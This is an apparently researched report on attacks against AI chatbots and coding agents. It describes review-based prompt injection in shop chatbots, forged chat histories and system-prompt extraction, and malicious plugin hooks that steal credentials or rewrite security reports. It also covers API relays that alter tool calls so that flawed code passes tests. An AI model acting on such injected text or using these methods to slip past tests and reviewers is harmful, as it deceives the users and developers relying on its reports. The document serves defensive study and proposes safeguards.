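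The researchers planted a review in the test shop that told the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the results. Averaged over the 11 models, the attack worked in 6–13% of runs when the review arrived as tool output. It worked in 28–41% when the plugin appended the review to the system message, as at least three of the real plugins do. It worked almost as often, in 24–38% of runs, when the review was in a user message.

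Newer and larger models were sometimes easier to manipulate. When the review was appended to the loose system message, OpenAI's o4-mini followed the review in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in nine, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku never did. The researchers suspect this is because stronger models are better at following whatever the system message contains. Putting tags around the copied text to mark it as data helped somewhat, mostly with OpenAI's models.

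### How a server can check the history

*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, by Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft, had already identified trust in client-supplied history as a design flaw in March 2025. It proposed that services either keep the history on the server or sign it. Kaya and colleagues recommend the same to plugin makers.

Signing can work with a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short value that depends on every character of a text and on a secret key. Suppose the date library's server holds a key k, which never leaves the server. After the model's first answer, the conversation c consists of the question m₁ and the answer m₂, each with its role label. The server computes

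t = MAC(k, c, m₁, m₂)

and sends t to the browser along with the answer. With the next question, the browser returns m₁, m₂ and t. The server computes the code again from the messages it has just received. If the result equals t, the server adds the new question, labels it "user" itself and calls the model. If the visitor has changed "4.1" to "4.2" or slipped in a system message, the result differs and the server rejects the request. The visitor cannot compute a matching code without k.

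The code has to cover the whole history, and the server has to check all of it. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that messages in the train operator Eurostar's chatbot could carry a signature to show that they had passed a content check. The security company Pen Test Partners found that the server checked only the newest message's signature, so the company's tester could send a harmless new message, alter the earlier ones and get the chatbot to reveal its system message.

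Even a complete check accepts an old history, because that history still matches its old code. A visitor who dislikes the last few turns can send back an earlier version and continue from there. To prevent this, the server has to record which code is the latest, so it might as well store the messages too. Russinovich and Salem worry about the cost of keeping every user's history, but that seems a smaller concern for a shop's support chat than for a large provider.

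Server-side storage needs its own access check. *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot*, an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a service that let anyone read another user's private conversation by changing the identifier in a web address.

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) tested this kind of check alongside other defences. The check caught all 126 changes to stored history on each model, with no false alarms. Comparing codes is bound to catch any change, so this mainly confirms that the software works. The more useful finding is that the alternative, common filters that look for suspicious wording, flagged 35–50% of harmless sessions.

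Other proposals extend such checks beyond the history. *A2AS* (2025) attaches a code to each prompt so that an application can reject and log altered ones. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, link such codes into a chain that covers the model's context as it changes. They report 100% detection and no false positives, but they ran the evaluation themselves, and Rajagopalan works for a security company.

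None of this makes the content of a conversation trustworthy. Giovanny and colleagues distinguish integrity from truth, since a server can correctly store and sign a false statement. The malicious review would pass every check because the plugin did copy it from the page. A new user message formatted to look like several earlier turns would also pass. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) explains that this can work because the model receives the history and the new message as one sequence of text and relies partly on meaning to tell them apart. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found a related weakness, in which models mistook text from users or tools for their own reasoning.

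A system that stores messages accurately can also preserve an attack for later. Spring's *CVE-2026-41713* (2026) warned developers using its AI software that the model could misinterpret a user's earlier input when the application loaded it from conversation memory.

The most important limit of a message authentication code (MAC) for inserted components is that the plugin, or the company behind it, holds the key. The MAC stops visitors from changing the history, but a malicious plugin can write a false history and compute a valid code for it. Giovanny and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantees. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable transcripts, considers both a server that forges or deletes messages and a user who invents context to blame the server for a bad answer. A MAC that only the server can compute cannot settle either dispute. Signatures from the model provider could help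 verify the model's own answers.

### What the plugin makers changed

Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight plugins about the forged histories in October 2024. Four replied within three days. The company behind the most popular plugin moved its message handling to the server by December and gave its customers stricter system messages. That fix covered about half of the affected sites.

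The maker of the most popular WordPress plugin replied that some workflows depend on modifying messages. It left the flaw in place but made the plugin log a warning when it detects a forgery. The concern is legitimate, but a server could approve each permitted change and issue a new code for it. The other six makers had not fixed the problem when the paper came out. In the April 2025 count, the seven unfixed plugins were on about 5,700 sites.

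The researchers also reported the problem with reviews to the makers of the two most popular plugins, and neither acted. They built two defences that plugin makers could adopt cheaply. One, UGCBuster, has a language model examine a page's structure and mark the parts that hold comments or reviews, so the site's owner can leave them out. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. The other has a language model add rules against misuse to a tool's instructions, such as allowing the Slack tool to post only to its configured channel. This cut the success of the attacks by 40–75%.

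Both defences are prototypes. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that it was unclear how well they would withstand attackers who adapt to them. A fixed channel would be safer still if the plugin enforced it in code, because the model could not then choose another.

Some practitioners doubt that forged history is a vulnerability. In *eurostar chatbot analysis*, mldangelo, who works on a tool for testing language models, argues that it matters only when the chatbot has tools, private data or special privileges. Otherwise, a visitor who gets past the filter has only made a public chatbot produce different text. This is a fair reading of the Eurostar case, because Eurostar had not connected the chatbot to its customer database, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security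 threats*.

The argument is weaker for plugins, where the site's owner pays for the unwanted text and tools are spreading quickly. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025. By April, Kaya and colleagues had found 144 of its chatbots with tools switched on. Of these, 42 used tools that the sites' own developers had defined, and leaked descriptions suggested functions such as order lookup, database access and password recovery. The researchers did not test those tools, because testing could have changed data on live sites.

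## Hooks and plugins inside coding agents

Hooks run inside coding agents, which can usually edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization*, a guide to the company's coding agent, suggests using hooks for chores such as tidying the code after every file change. Users can write their own hooks or get them by installing a *plugin*, a package of extra features for the agent.

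### How a hook runs

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events at which Claude Code can run a hook. A hook's configuration names an event and what to run. For many events it can also include a filter, such as "only file edits". Without a filter, the hook runs every time the event occurs.

Suppose the user in the repair example has a plugin with a hook that runs before file edits:

1. In row 6, the model writes a tool call to change "4.2" to "4.1".
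2. The harness checks its list of hooks and finds one for this event.
3. The harness starts the hook's command on the user's computer. It passes along the tool's name and arguments, the working folder and the location of the file that stores the conversation.
4. The command does whatever its author programmed. It can return a verdict on the edit, new arguments or text for the model.
5. The harness applies what came back, then makes the edit or blocks it.

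The model may never learn that the hook ran.

Anthropic warns that a hook command has the user's full permissions, so it can read, change or delete any file that the user can. It also inherits most of the user's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. The harness passes each hook the location of the stored conversation, so even a hook for a minor event can read earlier messages.

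The event determines what a hook can change in the conversation. In Claude Code, the main possibilities are:

| When the hook runs | Rows in the repair | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| When the user submits a request | 3 | Block the request or add text beside it |
| Before a tool call | 4, 6 and 8 | Block the call, approve it or replace its arguments |
| After a successful tool call | 7 and 9 | Replace the result before the model reads it, or add text beside it |
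| After a failed tool call | 5 | Add text beside the error |
| While the model's answer appears | 10 | Change the text on the screen |

Claude Code doesn't show text that a hook adds as a chat message, although it saves the text in the session's file. Anthropic advises hook authors to phrase the text as facts, because Claude may treat text that reads like a system command as prompt injection and show it to the user. That gives users some protection, but a false statement phrased as a fact may not trigger it.

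### Secret commands and altered results

A hook can take actions on the computer that don't appear in the model's input, or it can change that input. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each.

One of their test plugins was presented as a security audit tool. When the user asked for an audit, the model called the plugin, and a hook ran just before the call. The hook searched the environment variables for passwords and access keys and saved them in a temporary file. The user then received a normal audit report. Training a model to resist prompt injection would not help here, because the model never received an instruction that it could refuse.

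Another plugin checked source code for security flaws. Its tool correctly reported that an attacker might be able to run commands through the code, and that the code contained a password. A hook replaced this report with one that showed a pass and no vulnerabilities. The replacement appeared to come straight from the tool, so the model told the user that the code was safe. In Claude Code, the telemetry (usage data that a company can collect from its agents) still contains the original result, so an investigator could find the change by comparing the original with the replacement.

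Li and colleagues also tested two kinds of hooks in Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 50 attack goals from an existing collection. Hooks that carried out the attack themselves succeeded 46 times (92%), while hooks that only added malicious text and relied on the model to call a tool succeeded 28 times (56%).

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's role, but this explains only part of it. In 12 of the 22 failures, the hook never started, so the model never received the text. In the 38 runs where the hook did start, the attack succeeded 28 times (about 74%). Requiring the model to cooperate therefore gave little protection in this test, though other models might refuse more often.

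### Vercel's plugin and the commands it collected

Vercel, a web hosting company, released a plugin to help the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor work with its platform. Its announcement said that the plugin observed file edits and terminal commands to add relevant knowledge to the agent's context. The plugin came with more than 47 *skills*, sets of instructions that an agent can load for particular tasks.

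In April 2026, the developer Akshay Chugh wrote that the plugin also sent data to Vercel. By default, it sent the full text of every shell command, according to a passage from his post quoted in the Hacker News discussion *The Vercel plugin on Claude Code wants to read your prompts*. Such commands can contain file paths, project names and details of a company's servers. TechRadar's *'That felt wrong'* reported that users could turn the collection off, but the instructions were in the plugin's folder and did not appear during installation.

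Vercel also wanted the text of users' prompts, and it asked permission for this. A hook added instructions to Claude's context telling Claude to ask the user, so the question appeared in the chat as if it were Claude's own. A commenter who publishes hooks suggested that Claude Code should mark such questions as coming from a plugin.

The plugin was also active in projects that had nothing to do with Vercel. According to another passage quoted in the discussion, it checked its rules on every prompt and every tool call. It also added about 19,000 tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) to each session. The data collection was a bigger problem than the cost, because a programmer working on a client's confidential project could unknowingly send Vercel details of it.

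An engineer who had worked on the plugin, with the username andrewqu, replied on Hacker News that Vercel kept it active everywhere because the company also wanted to help people start new projects. He said the data was anonymous because Vercel linked it only to a random identifier. Vercel collected prompt text only from users who agreed, and a single setting turned off all data collection without disabling the plugin. He promised to make that setting easier to find.

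A random identifier does not make the data anonymous if the commands contain names, email addresses or a client's name. The engineer's assurance about prompts is more persuasive, because the plugin treated a failure to answer as a refusal.

He defended how the plugin asked for consent, calling it "a real constraint of how Claude Code's plugin architecture works today", and invited better suggestions. One commenter pointed out that Vercel's instructions had people install the plugin with a command-line program written by a Vercel employee, and that this program could have asked for consent. Another wanted evidence that, before the complaint, Vercel had tried to get Anthropic to improve the plugin system. Chugh still didn't see why Vercel needed the prompts, but he was angrier at Anthropic for allowing plugins to do this.

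The objection about the installer is strong, at least for people who used it. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 also describes how a hook can show a message directly to the user. The message can't collect an answer, but it can explain what a plugin collects and how to turn that off. Plugins can now also draw in Claude Code's interface, which should let them ask a properly labelled question. These features may not have existed in April, so they don't settle whether the engineer was right at the time.

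According to commenters, section 1D of Anthropic's existing policy says that plugins "must not collect extraneous conversation data, even for logging purposes." One commenter said Vercel's plugin broke this rule, and the hook publisher complained that nothing in Claude Code enforced it. It is hard to see why Vercel needed the commands from projects that did not use its platform, though it could dispute the meaning of "extraneous". The plugin was still in Anthropic's directory in June 2026, when its page, Anthropic's *Vercel*, showed 227,688 installs.

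Vercel later described a less intrusive design. A hook still adds an overview of the platform when a session begins, but by default the plugin no longer adds skills on every tool call and instead lets the coding agent decide when to load them. This reduces the text added to unrelated sessions, but it concerns only what the plugin adds to the context, not what it sends to Vercel.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code has listed a plugin's hooks before installation since version 2.1.145, though this change may be unrelated to Vercel. With such a list, users would have seen that the Vercel plugin contained hooks, but not necessarily that one of those hooks sent their commands to Vercel.

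### How an update can add a hook

As with browser extensions, a review before installation does not cover later versions. Li and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes a harmless plugin, waits for people to install it and then adds a malicious hook in an update. In their Claude Code test, an update added three hooks to a plugin the user already trusted. Claude Code loaded them without notifying the user or asking for approval.

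The attacker needs neither access to the victim's computer nor a flaw in the harness, but the victim must install the plugin and receive the update. How easily that happens depends on the marketplace, the catalogue from which the user installs plugins. According to Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, which cites Anthropic's documentation, plugins from official marketplaces update automatically by default, while those from third-party marketplaces do not.

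The attacker may also be someone other than the plugin's author. Red Hat (2026) says users have to trust the developer's whole release process, because anyone who breaks into it can reach every machine that installs or updates the plugin. Red Hat adds that the marketplace has no central vetting, no code signing and no sandbox for running plugins.

Li and colleagues built HookPry, an automated testing system, to measure what malicious hooks could do. It ran 40 test attacks on 25 combinations of harness and model, for 1,000 runs in total. The attacks had ten kinds of goal, including stealing data, altering source code and loosening the agent's security settings. All the files and passwords were fake. A run counted as a success only if separate checks confirmed the attack's full effect, not just that the hook had started.

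Of the 1,000 runs, 770 (77.0%) succeeded, 34 partly succeeded and 196 failed. No harness explicitly blocked an attack. Success rates varied widely between harnesses:

| Harness | Confirmed success |
|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.5% |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% |
| OpenCode | 90.6% |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% |
| Codex CLI | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% |

The runs assume that the plugin is installed and the update has arrived, so these figures measure only what happens next, not how often an attack would succeed against real users. Li and colleagues also say they focused on plugins for OpenClaw, OpenHarness, Codex CLI and Claude Code, but the three highest rates come from other harnesses. The evidence that hooks can do serious damage is therefore broader than the evidence that updates can add them unnoticed.

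On Codex CLI, the success rate was the same with every model tested, and on OpenClaw and Claude Code it varied only slightly between models. On OpenHarness, it ranged from 62.5% with GitHub Copilot to 85.0% with Kimi-K2.6. Li and colleagues explain that some hooks run only when the model uses a particular tool, and models differ in how often they use it. Once the triggering event occurs, the harness runs the hook regardless of the model.

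They also tested whether scanners could find the malicious hooks before the hooks ran, using 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, found none of the malicious plugins. Semgrep, a code scanner they set up with five general rules, found 19, and their own hook scanner found 20. Together, the three found 21 and missed 19 (47.5%). None raised a false alarm, but the harmless plugins were simple test cases, and real ones might trigger some.

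A company could probably write better rules than these, and Li and colleagues did not test specialised commercial products or tools that watch a hook while it runs. The result is still a good reason not to approve an update only because a scanner found nothing. Li and colleagues say they have reported their findings to the makers of every affected harness and are waiting for replies.

### Approval, labels and restricted access

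The most direct remedy is for the harness to ask the user before it runs any new or changed hook, as Li and colleagues recommend. In a version of HookPry where new hooks could not inherit the plugin's existing approval, the success rate was 0%. But this figure follows from the design of that version, not from a measurement, and it does not account for users who approve a malicious hook because its name sounds harmless. A useful approval request would show the event, the full command, and what had changed since the last version.

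The approval also has to cover the files that the command runs, because an update could otherwise replace a script without changing the hook's configuration. Li and colleagues propose a signature that links the plugin's configuration to its contents. The signature would expose changes by outsiders, but it would not help if the developer was the attacker or had lost control of the signing key.

Claude Code already helps users review hooks with a menu that shows where each hook came from and the full text of what it runs. But users have to open the menu, and they can't use it to turn off an individual hook. Someone who wants a plugin's other features without one of its hooks depends on the developer to provide a switch, as Vercel did. The list of a plugin's components that Claude Code shows before installation can also be incomplete. Anthropic says that for some plugins from local or custom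 marketplaces, Claude Code finds the components only during installation.

Claude Code's trust check for hooks that come with a project depends on the type of session. In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run hooks from settings files until the user says they trust the folder. In a non-interactive session, which companies often use for automated jobs, it treats the folder as trusted without prompting the user. Anthropic advises people to review the project's settings before such a run or to turn hooks off for it.

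Companies can also *pin* a plugin, which means keeping one version until someone has reviewed the next. This prevents silent updates but also delays security fixes, so reviews have to be prompt. Pinning doesn't help if a hook downloads new code whenever it runs.

The marketplace can also review updates for everyone. According to a user's post on Cursor's forum, *Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary. Documentation gaps*, Cursor says it manually reviews every update before publishing it. The user could not tell from the documentation whether Cursor then installs updates automatically or lets people pin a version.

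Visible labels would have helped with Vercel's consent question. Claude Code labels hooks only when they require the user to confirm a tool call, in which case the prompt names the plugin. It could do the same for questions and text that a plugin adds to the conversation. For altered tool results, Li and colleagues recommend that the harness keep the original and record what changed it.

Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses such information. A separate model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions. Hooks can send it notes, but it treats notes from plugins as unverified and checks any claim of user approval in a note against the user's own messages. The main model would also benefit from being able to distinguish what the user wrote from what a plugin added.

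Most hooks do not need all the permissions they inherit. A hook that formats code, for example, needs the project's files but not the user's passwords or an internet connection. In the HookPry tests, attacks that needed an outside server to control the computer succeeded about 42% of the time on average, compared with more than 93% for attacks that loosened the agent's settings. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to restrictions on network and file access. Claude Code has an optional setting that removes some environment variables before a hook starts, which would make passwords harder to steal.

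Restricting a hook's process does not stop the hook from altering tool results, because the harness provides a channel for hooks to return altered text. Changing results should therefore require a separate permission, which a hook that tidies code would not receive. The newer hooks that run inside Claude Code's process will probably be harder to restrict, since the operating system can't easily give them less access than the harness.

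Claude Code lets users limit a plugin's reach by installing it for one project only. Installing Vercel's plugin this way would have kept it out of users' unrelated work. Some commenters wanted plugins to declare which kinds of projects they are for, so that the harness could enforce the limit. Administrators can go further and block all hooks except those their company has approved.

### The same hooks as safeguards

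Banning hooks altogether would be a mistake, because security teams use them too. Anthropic's documentation includes a hook that stops Claude from running a command that would delete a whole folder. Another example replaces a command's output with the word "redacted". A company could use this feature to keep passwords away from the model, although the same feature lets a malicious hook forge a security report.

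In Claude Code, users and plugins cannot remove hooks that an administrator has set up. If several hooks return conflicting decisions about a tool call, a refusal overrides an approval, so a malicious plugin cannot approve a call that the administrator's hook has refused.

A hook that checks tool calls misses content that reaches the model in other ways. If a user mentions a file in a prompt with the @ sign, Claude Code normally adds the file's contents without a tool call, so a hook that guards file reading never runs. A hook on tool calls also does not check the commands that another plugin's hooks run, because these are not tool calls either. If the hook crashes or takes too long, it may let an action through, depending on how the company has configured it.

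## How a relay can change what an agent does

A relay can change a command before the agent runs it without installing anything on the user's computer. The relay usually runs on someone else's machine, and the harness receives only what the relay sends back. A hook runs on the user's own computer, where the harness can list it and could keep the original of anything the hook changes.

### Why people use relays

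Companies use relays, usually called gateways, to manage model access for many developers. According to Anthropic, a gateway keeps the provider's key on the company's server and gives each developer a separate credential. The company can then track usage, set budgets, log every request and change providers without reconfiguring developers' machines. Connecting Claude Code to a gateway takes little more than an address and a credential. Claude Code then treats the gateway as the Claude service and, as Anthropic notes, cannot detect where the gateway forwards its requests. Claude Code includes a gateway that companies can run themselves, but Anthropic does not endorse, maintain or audit third-party gateways.

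Individuals are more likely to want a lower price, or access from a country that the provider does not serve. OpenAI's service for developers, for example, is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell model access, used across 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. The count excludes OpenRouter, a large commercial relay that documents where it sends requests, and relays that people run with their own keys.

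Relays also give people one key for many models. OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, as Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

It is less clear how many agents work this way. Luo and colleagues call the arrangement "bring your own key" and say in their abstract that roughly 88% of mainstream agents use it. Their survey supports a narrower claim. Among the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, they found 25 agents and similar programs for which a custom address made sense. Of these, 23 (92%) accepted the user's own key or a custom address. The 88% in the abstract would correspond to 22.

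The survey also counted programs that allow a relay rather than people who use one. Because the sample came from a relay's own customers, a high figure was almost certain. Popular agents evidently accept custom addresses, but the survey didn't measure how much of their traffic passes through relays.

### Two encrypted connections

Agents and providers encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the same protocol that protects ordinary websites. TLS protects a single connection between two endpoints. With a relay in the middle, there are two connections, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, explain:

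1. The harness opens an encrypted connection to the relay and sends the transcript, along with a credential that the relay accepts.
2. The relay decrypts the request, reads which model the user wants, chooses an account with the provider and attaches that account's key.
3. The relay opens a second encrypted connection and sends the request to the provider.
4. The provider's response arrives through the second connection. The relay decrypts it, encrypts it again and sends it to the harness through the first.

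Everything between the two connections is plain text. In Xie and colleagues' example of a coding agent, this includes an access key and a tool call that installs a software package.

A relay can change a provider's response without breaking the encryption. The harness checks a certificate that proves it has reached the relay, and the relay can check one that proves it has reached the provider, but neither certificate lets the harness verify what the provider sent. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) notes that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the client and the model, and reports finding nine relays that injected malicious code.

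The user's own settings send traffic to a relay, so the relay does not have to break the encryption, forge a certificate or hijack the traffic's route. A network attacker, such as someone who has taken over a public Wi-Fi point, has to do one of these.

A relay also has an advantage over someone attempting prompt injection, because it can wait for the model to give a correct answer and then change it. As with the hook that collected passwords, training the model to resist malicious instructions does not help.

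### The missing check on a command's origin

Luo and colleagues call this weakness the *response-path integrity gap*. In their notation, which splits a response r into prose x and an execution-bearing field c, exec(c) means that the harness runs c. If the harness is connected directly to the provider, it can reasonably assume that c came from the model. If there is a relay, the harness should first check that

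auth_S(c) = 1,

which means that the model S really produced c. It has no way to do this, because the provider does not sign c. If a relay replaces c with another field c′ that fits the tool's schema, the harness runs c′ in exactly the same way.

The attacker succeeds when two conditions hold:

exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r).

Here r′ is the altered response, and view(r′) is everything the developer can inspect afterwards. The agent has to do something different from what the model's original response called for, and view(r′) has to look plausible.

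Suppose version 4.0 of the date library in the repair example has a known security flaw. In row 6, the model writes a tool call that changes "4.2" to "4.1", and the relay changes "4.1" to "4.0" before the call reaches the harness. The harness edits the file, the build succeeds, and the model reports in row 10 that the problem is fixed.

This meets the first condition but only partly meets the second. The file now names version 4.0, but the explanation in row 6 still names 4.1. A developer who compares them will notice the mismatch, unless the relay has changed the explanation too. Luo and colleagues excluded visible changes, such as swapped dependencies, from their experiments and studied less obvious edits to code.

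The relay can hide the change from the model. The harness sends the altered row 6 back as part of the history, but that request passes through the relay, which can restore "4.1" before the provider receives it. The user's computer and the provider would then hold different versions of the same conversation, and neither version would look wrong on its own.

Luo and colleagues describe how a relay can, besides changing a value, change which tool the agent calls, add a call after the model has refused to make one, and alter the marker that shows whether a response is finished. In the repair, a tool call added to row 10 would keep the agent working after the model had stopped. A relay can also make altered responses hard to spot. The content filters that Luo and colleagues tried caught at most 30% of the altered code.

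An attacker who breaks into a company's own gateway gains the same power over its developers' agents as a dishonest relay operator has. Ordinary relays reorder fields and change spacing as they forward messages, so a harness that rejected every response with a changed byte would reject legitimate traffic too.

### Passing tests and hidden flaws

A relay can add a security flaw to code that still passes its tests, and the agent then reports a verified fix. Luo and colleagues call this *false-green verification*. It can happen because tests usually check whether a program works as intended and rarely check whether an attacker could misuse it.

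To measure this, the researchers set up their own relay with new-api, a widely used open-source program, and sent requests through it to five models. One experiment used bug reports about Django, a framework for building websites, from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests. They paired the bug fixes with hidden checks for particular kinds of security flaw, such as a login bypass. The relay then altered the model's edit to introduce the flaw. The researchers could do this reliably for 12 of the 18 Django problems, which gave 60 cases across the five models.

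A second experiment used 100 programming exercises per model from the APPS collection. The researchers compared altering the response with leaving it untouched, using ordinary prompt injection, and having a relay alter the request instead.

| | Django: public tests passed | Django: hidden check defeated | APPS: public tests passed | APPS: hidden check defeated, among solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
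| No attack | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 47.7% | 21.6% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| Relay alters the request | 53.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Relay alters the response | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

The Django result is weaker than Luo and colleagues report. They write that the relay defeated the hidden check in 69.0% of cases "with public tests still passing", but the public tests passed in only 51.7% of the same set of cases. Both outcomes together, which constitute false-green verification, must therefore have occurred in between about 21% and 52% of cases. The 69.0% also excludes the six problems where the researchers had no reliable way to add a flaw. Counting those as failed attacks would lower it to about 46%.

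Even without an attack, the hidden check failed in 10.5% of the Django cases. Models sometimes write insecure code that passes its tests. An attack through a relay makes such flaws far more common and lets the attacker choose them.

The APPS result is better evidence of false-green verification because it counts only solutions that passed the public tests, and 99.7% of those contained the hidden flaw. The pass rate fell by only three percentage points, to 62.4%, which implies that about 62% of all the exercises ended with passing tests and a hidden flaw. Because the relay decides what code arrives, the 99.7% mainly shows that the public tests did not check for the flaw.

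Luo and colleagues also tried the attack on Claude Code with a Django problem that needed a one-line fix. The relay changed one line so that the website would display text from strangers without first making it safe. This would allow *cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in other people's browsers. With all five models, the tests passed and Claude Code reported a verified fix.

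The test results and the agent's report would not reveal the change, but the altered line does appear in the *diff*, the list of changed lines that programmers review before accepting an edit. Luo and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that nothing a developer routinely inspects would reveal it. A reviewer who knows Django well might recognise the danger, and they acknowledge that a monitor inspecting the edits could flag some of them after tuning for the project. Careful review remains useful, but a developer who relies on passing tests would probably accept the code.

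All these figures come from single runs on the researchers' own relay. Newer models have since replaced some of the five, but this matters less than usual because a relay can change even a better model's answer after the model writes it.

### Agents that do other work

The attack also works outside programming. Luo and colleagues tested it with the Agent Security Bench (ASB), a set of tests for agents in ten different roles. The table shows how often each method got the agent to carry out the attacker's action. Here, prompt injection means a malicious instruction placed directly in the prompt.

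| Model | Prompt injection | Relay alters the response | Relay alters the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.1% | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.6% | 61.9% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 60.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.8% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| Average | 42.6% | 89.1% | 98.9% |

The averages of 89.1% and 42.6% are for attacks that differ in difficulty, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, because only prompt injection has to get past the model's training.

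The lower rate for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that the model still has some influence, possibly because it reads the result of the altered tool call on the next turn and can then refuse to continue.

On AgentDojo, another set of agent tests, the relay attack succeeded in 72.5% of 949 cases. The agent still completed the user's own task in 50.3% of them, compared with 11.4% under prompt injection. Completing the task makes the attack more dangerous, because people are more likely to investigate when an agent fails to do what they asked.

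Defences against prompt injection only partly protected the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, the relay's success rate on AgentDojo was 74.6% without a defence. Marking outside text as data reduced it to 52.9%, and repeating the user's instructions reduced it to 52.0%. CaMeL, a stricter design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, reduced it to 14.5%, but the rate rose to 50.1% once the researchers adapted the relay to CaMeL. Against this adapted relay, the agent using CaMeL completed 37.9% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 87.2% without any attack or defence.

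### Changes on the way to the model

A relay can also change the request instead of the response. In the repair example, it could alter the error message in row 5 to say that 4.0 is the newest version of the library. The model would then choose 4.0 and explain the choice, so the prose and the tool call would match, and both would have come from the model.

In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) studied how such changes affect factual answers. They asked seven models questions from three general-knowledge collections and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly. Then they altered the questions in one of three ways, asked each one ten times and took the most common answer.

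| What the attacker added | Average share of answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| An instruction to give a wrong answer | 55.3% |
| A false statement about the subject | 42.9% |
| A statement about something else | 26.3% |

The highest rate was 85.3%, for GPT-4o-mini with the instruction to answer wrongly. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that this model may just be very good at following instructions. That seems right, so the rate is weak evidence of what the model knows. A user can legitimately ask for a wrong answer, for instance to write a quiz, and the model had no way to know that this user hadn't asked for one.

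The false statements better test whether a model keeps relying on its own knowledge. GPT-4o, the largest model, still answered 75–93% of the questions correctly, depending on the collection, while the much smaller Phi-3.5-mini answered only 29–31%. All seven models are now old, and false statements may mislead newer ones less.

Newer models do not necessarily resist altered requests. In Luo and colleagues' ASB tests, altering the request worked in at least 96% of cases on every model, more often on average than altering the response. The model receives the relay's words as if the user had written them. The results were less consistent for code, where altered requests defeated the hidden check in 55.6% of the Django cases but in none of the APPS solutions that passed their tests. A relay that changes the request still depends on the model to do what the attacker wants.

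To stop this kind of attack, a signature scheme has to cover the request as well as the model's answer, as the one that Luo and colleagues propose does. Fastowski and colleagues point out that if the provider signed only the answer, it would be signing a genuine answer that contained the falsehood.

Fastowski and colleagues suggest warning users when the model seems unusually uncertain. Providers can return the probability the model gave each token of its answer, and these probabilities tended to be lower after an attack. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise the difference. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the classifiers averaged 94.8% for the instruction to answer wrongly and 86.7% for false statements. They did worse when recognising all three kinds of attack at once.

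The researchers did not test attackers who try to keep the model's uncertainty low. A relay might not need to do this, because the probabilities return through the same connection as the answer, so the relay could change them too.

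## Malicious and compromised relays found in use

Luo and colleagues attacked agents through their own relay, so their results don't show whether relays on the market attack their customers. Liu and colleagues tested 428 publicly available relays. They bought access to 28 from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. Nine of the 428 put malicious code into the responses they returned.

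### How the researchers tested 428 relays

Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes the method from the full paper. For each relay, the researchers followed the same steps:

1. They opened an account and obtained a key for the relay.
2. They sent a coding agent's requests through it. The agent worked in a sandbox on a random selection of tasks, some written by the researchers and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a public set of command-line problems. Such tasks make an agent run shell commands, install packages and edit files, which gives a dishonest relay something worth changing.
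3. They ran every tool call that came back and watched the sandbox for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes.
4. A separate agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classed each one as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

Honest relays that only reformat messages fall into the harmless rewriting category. The researchers counted a relay as injecting code only if it turned a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. A relay that inserted a security flaw into the user's own source code, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments, might not have met this standard.

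A relay that only copies secrets leaves its responses unchanged, so the researchers needed another way to catch it. They passed their own credentials through the relays, including access keys for Amazon's cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ether. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes such a *canary credential* as a monitored key that reveals unauthorised use. Nobody else had a legitimate reason to use these keys, so any outside activity on them meant that someone had copied them. The method does not detect copied keys that are never used.

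### Four kinds of attack

Liu and colleagues define two basic attacks, altering tool calls and stealing secrets, and two refinements of the tool-call attack. The examples below show these attacks during the repair of the failing build.

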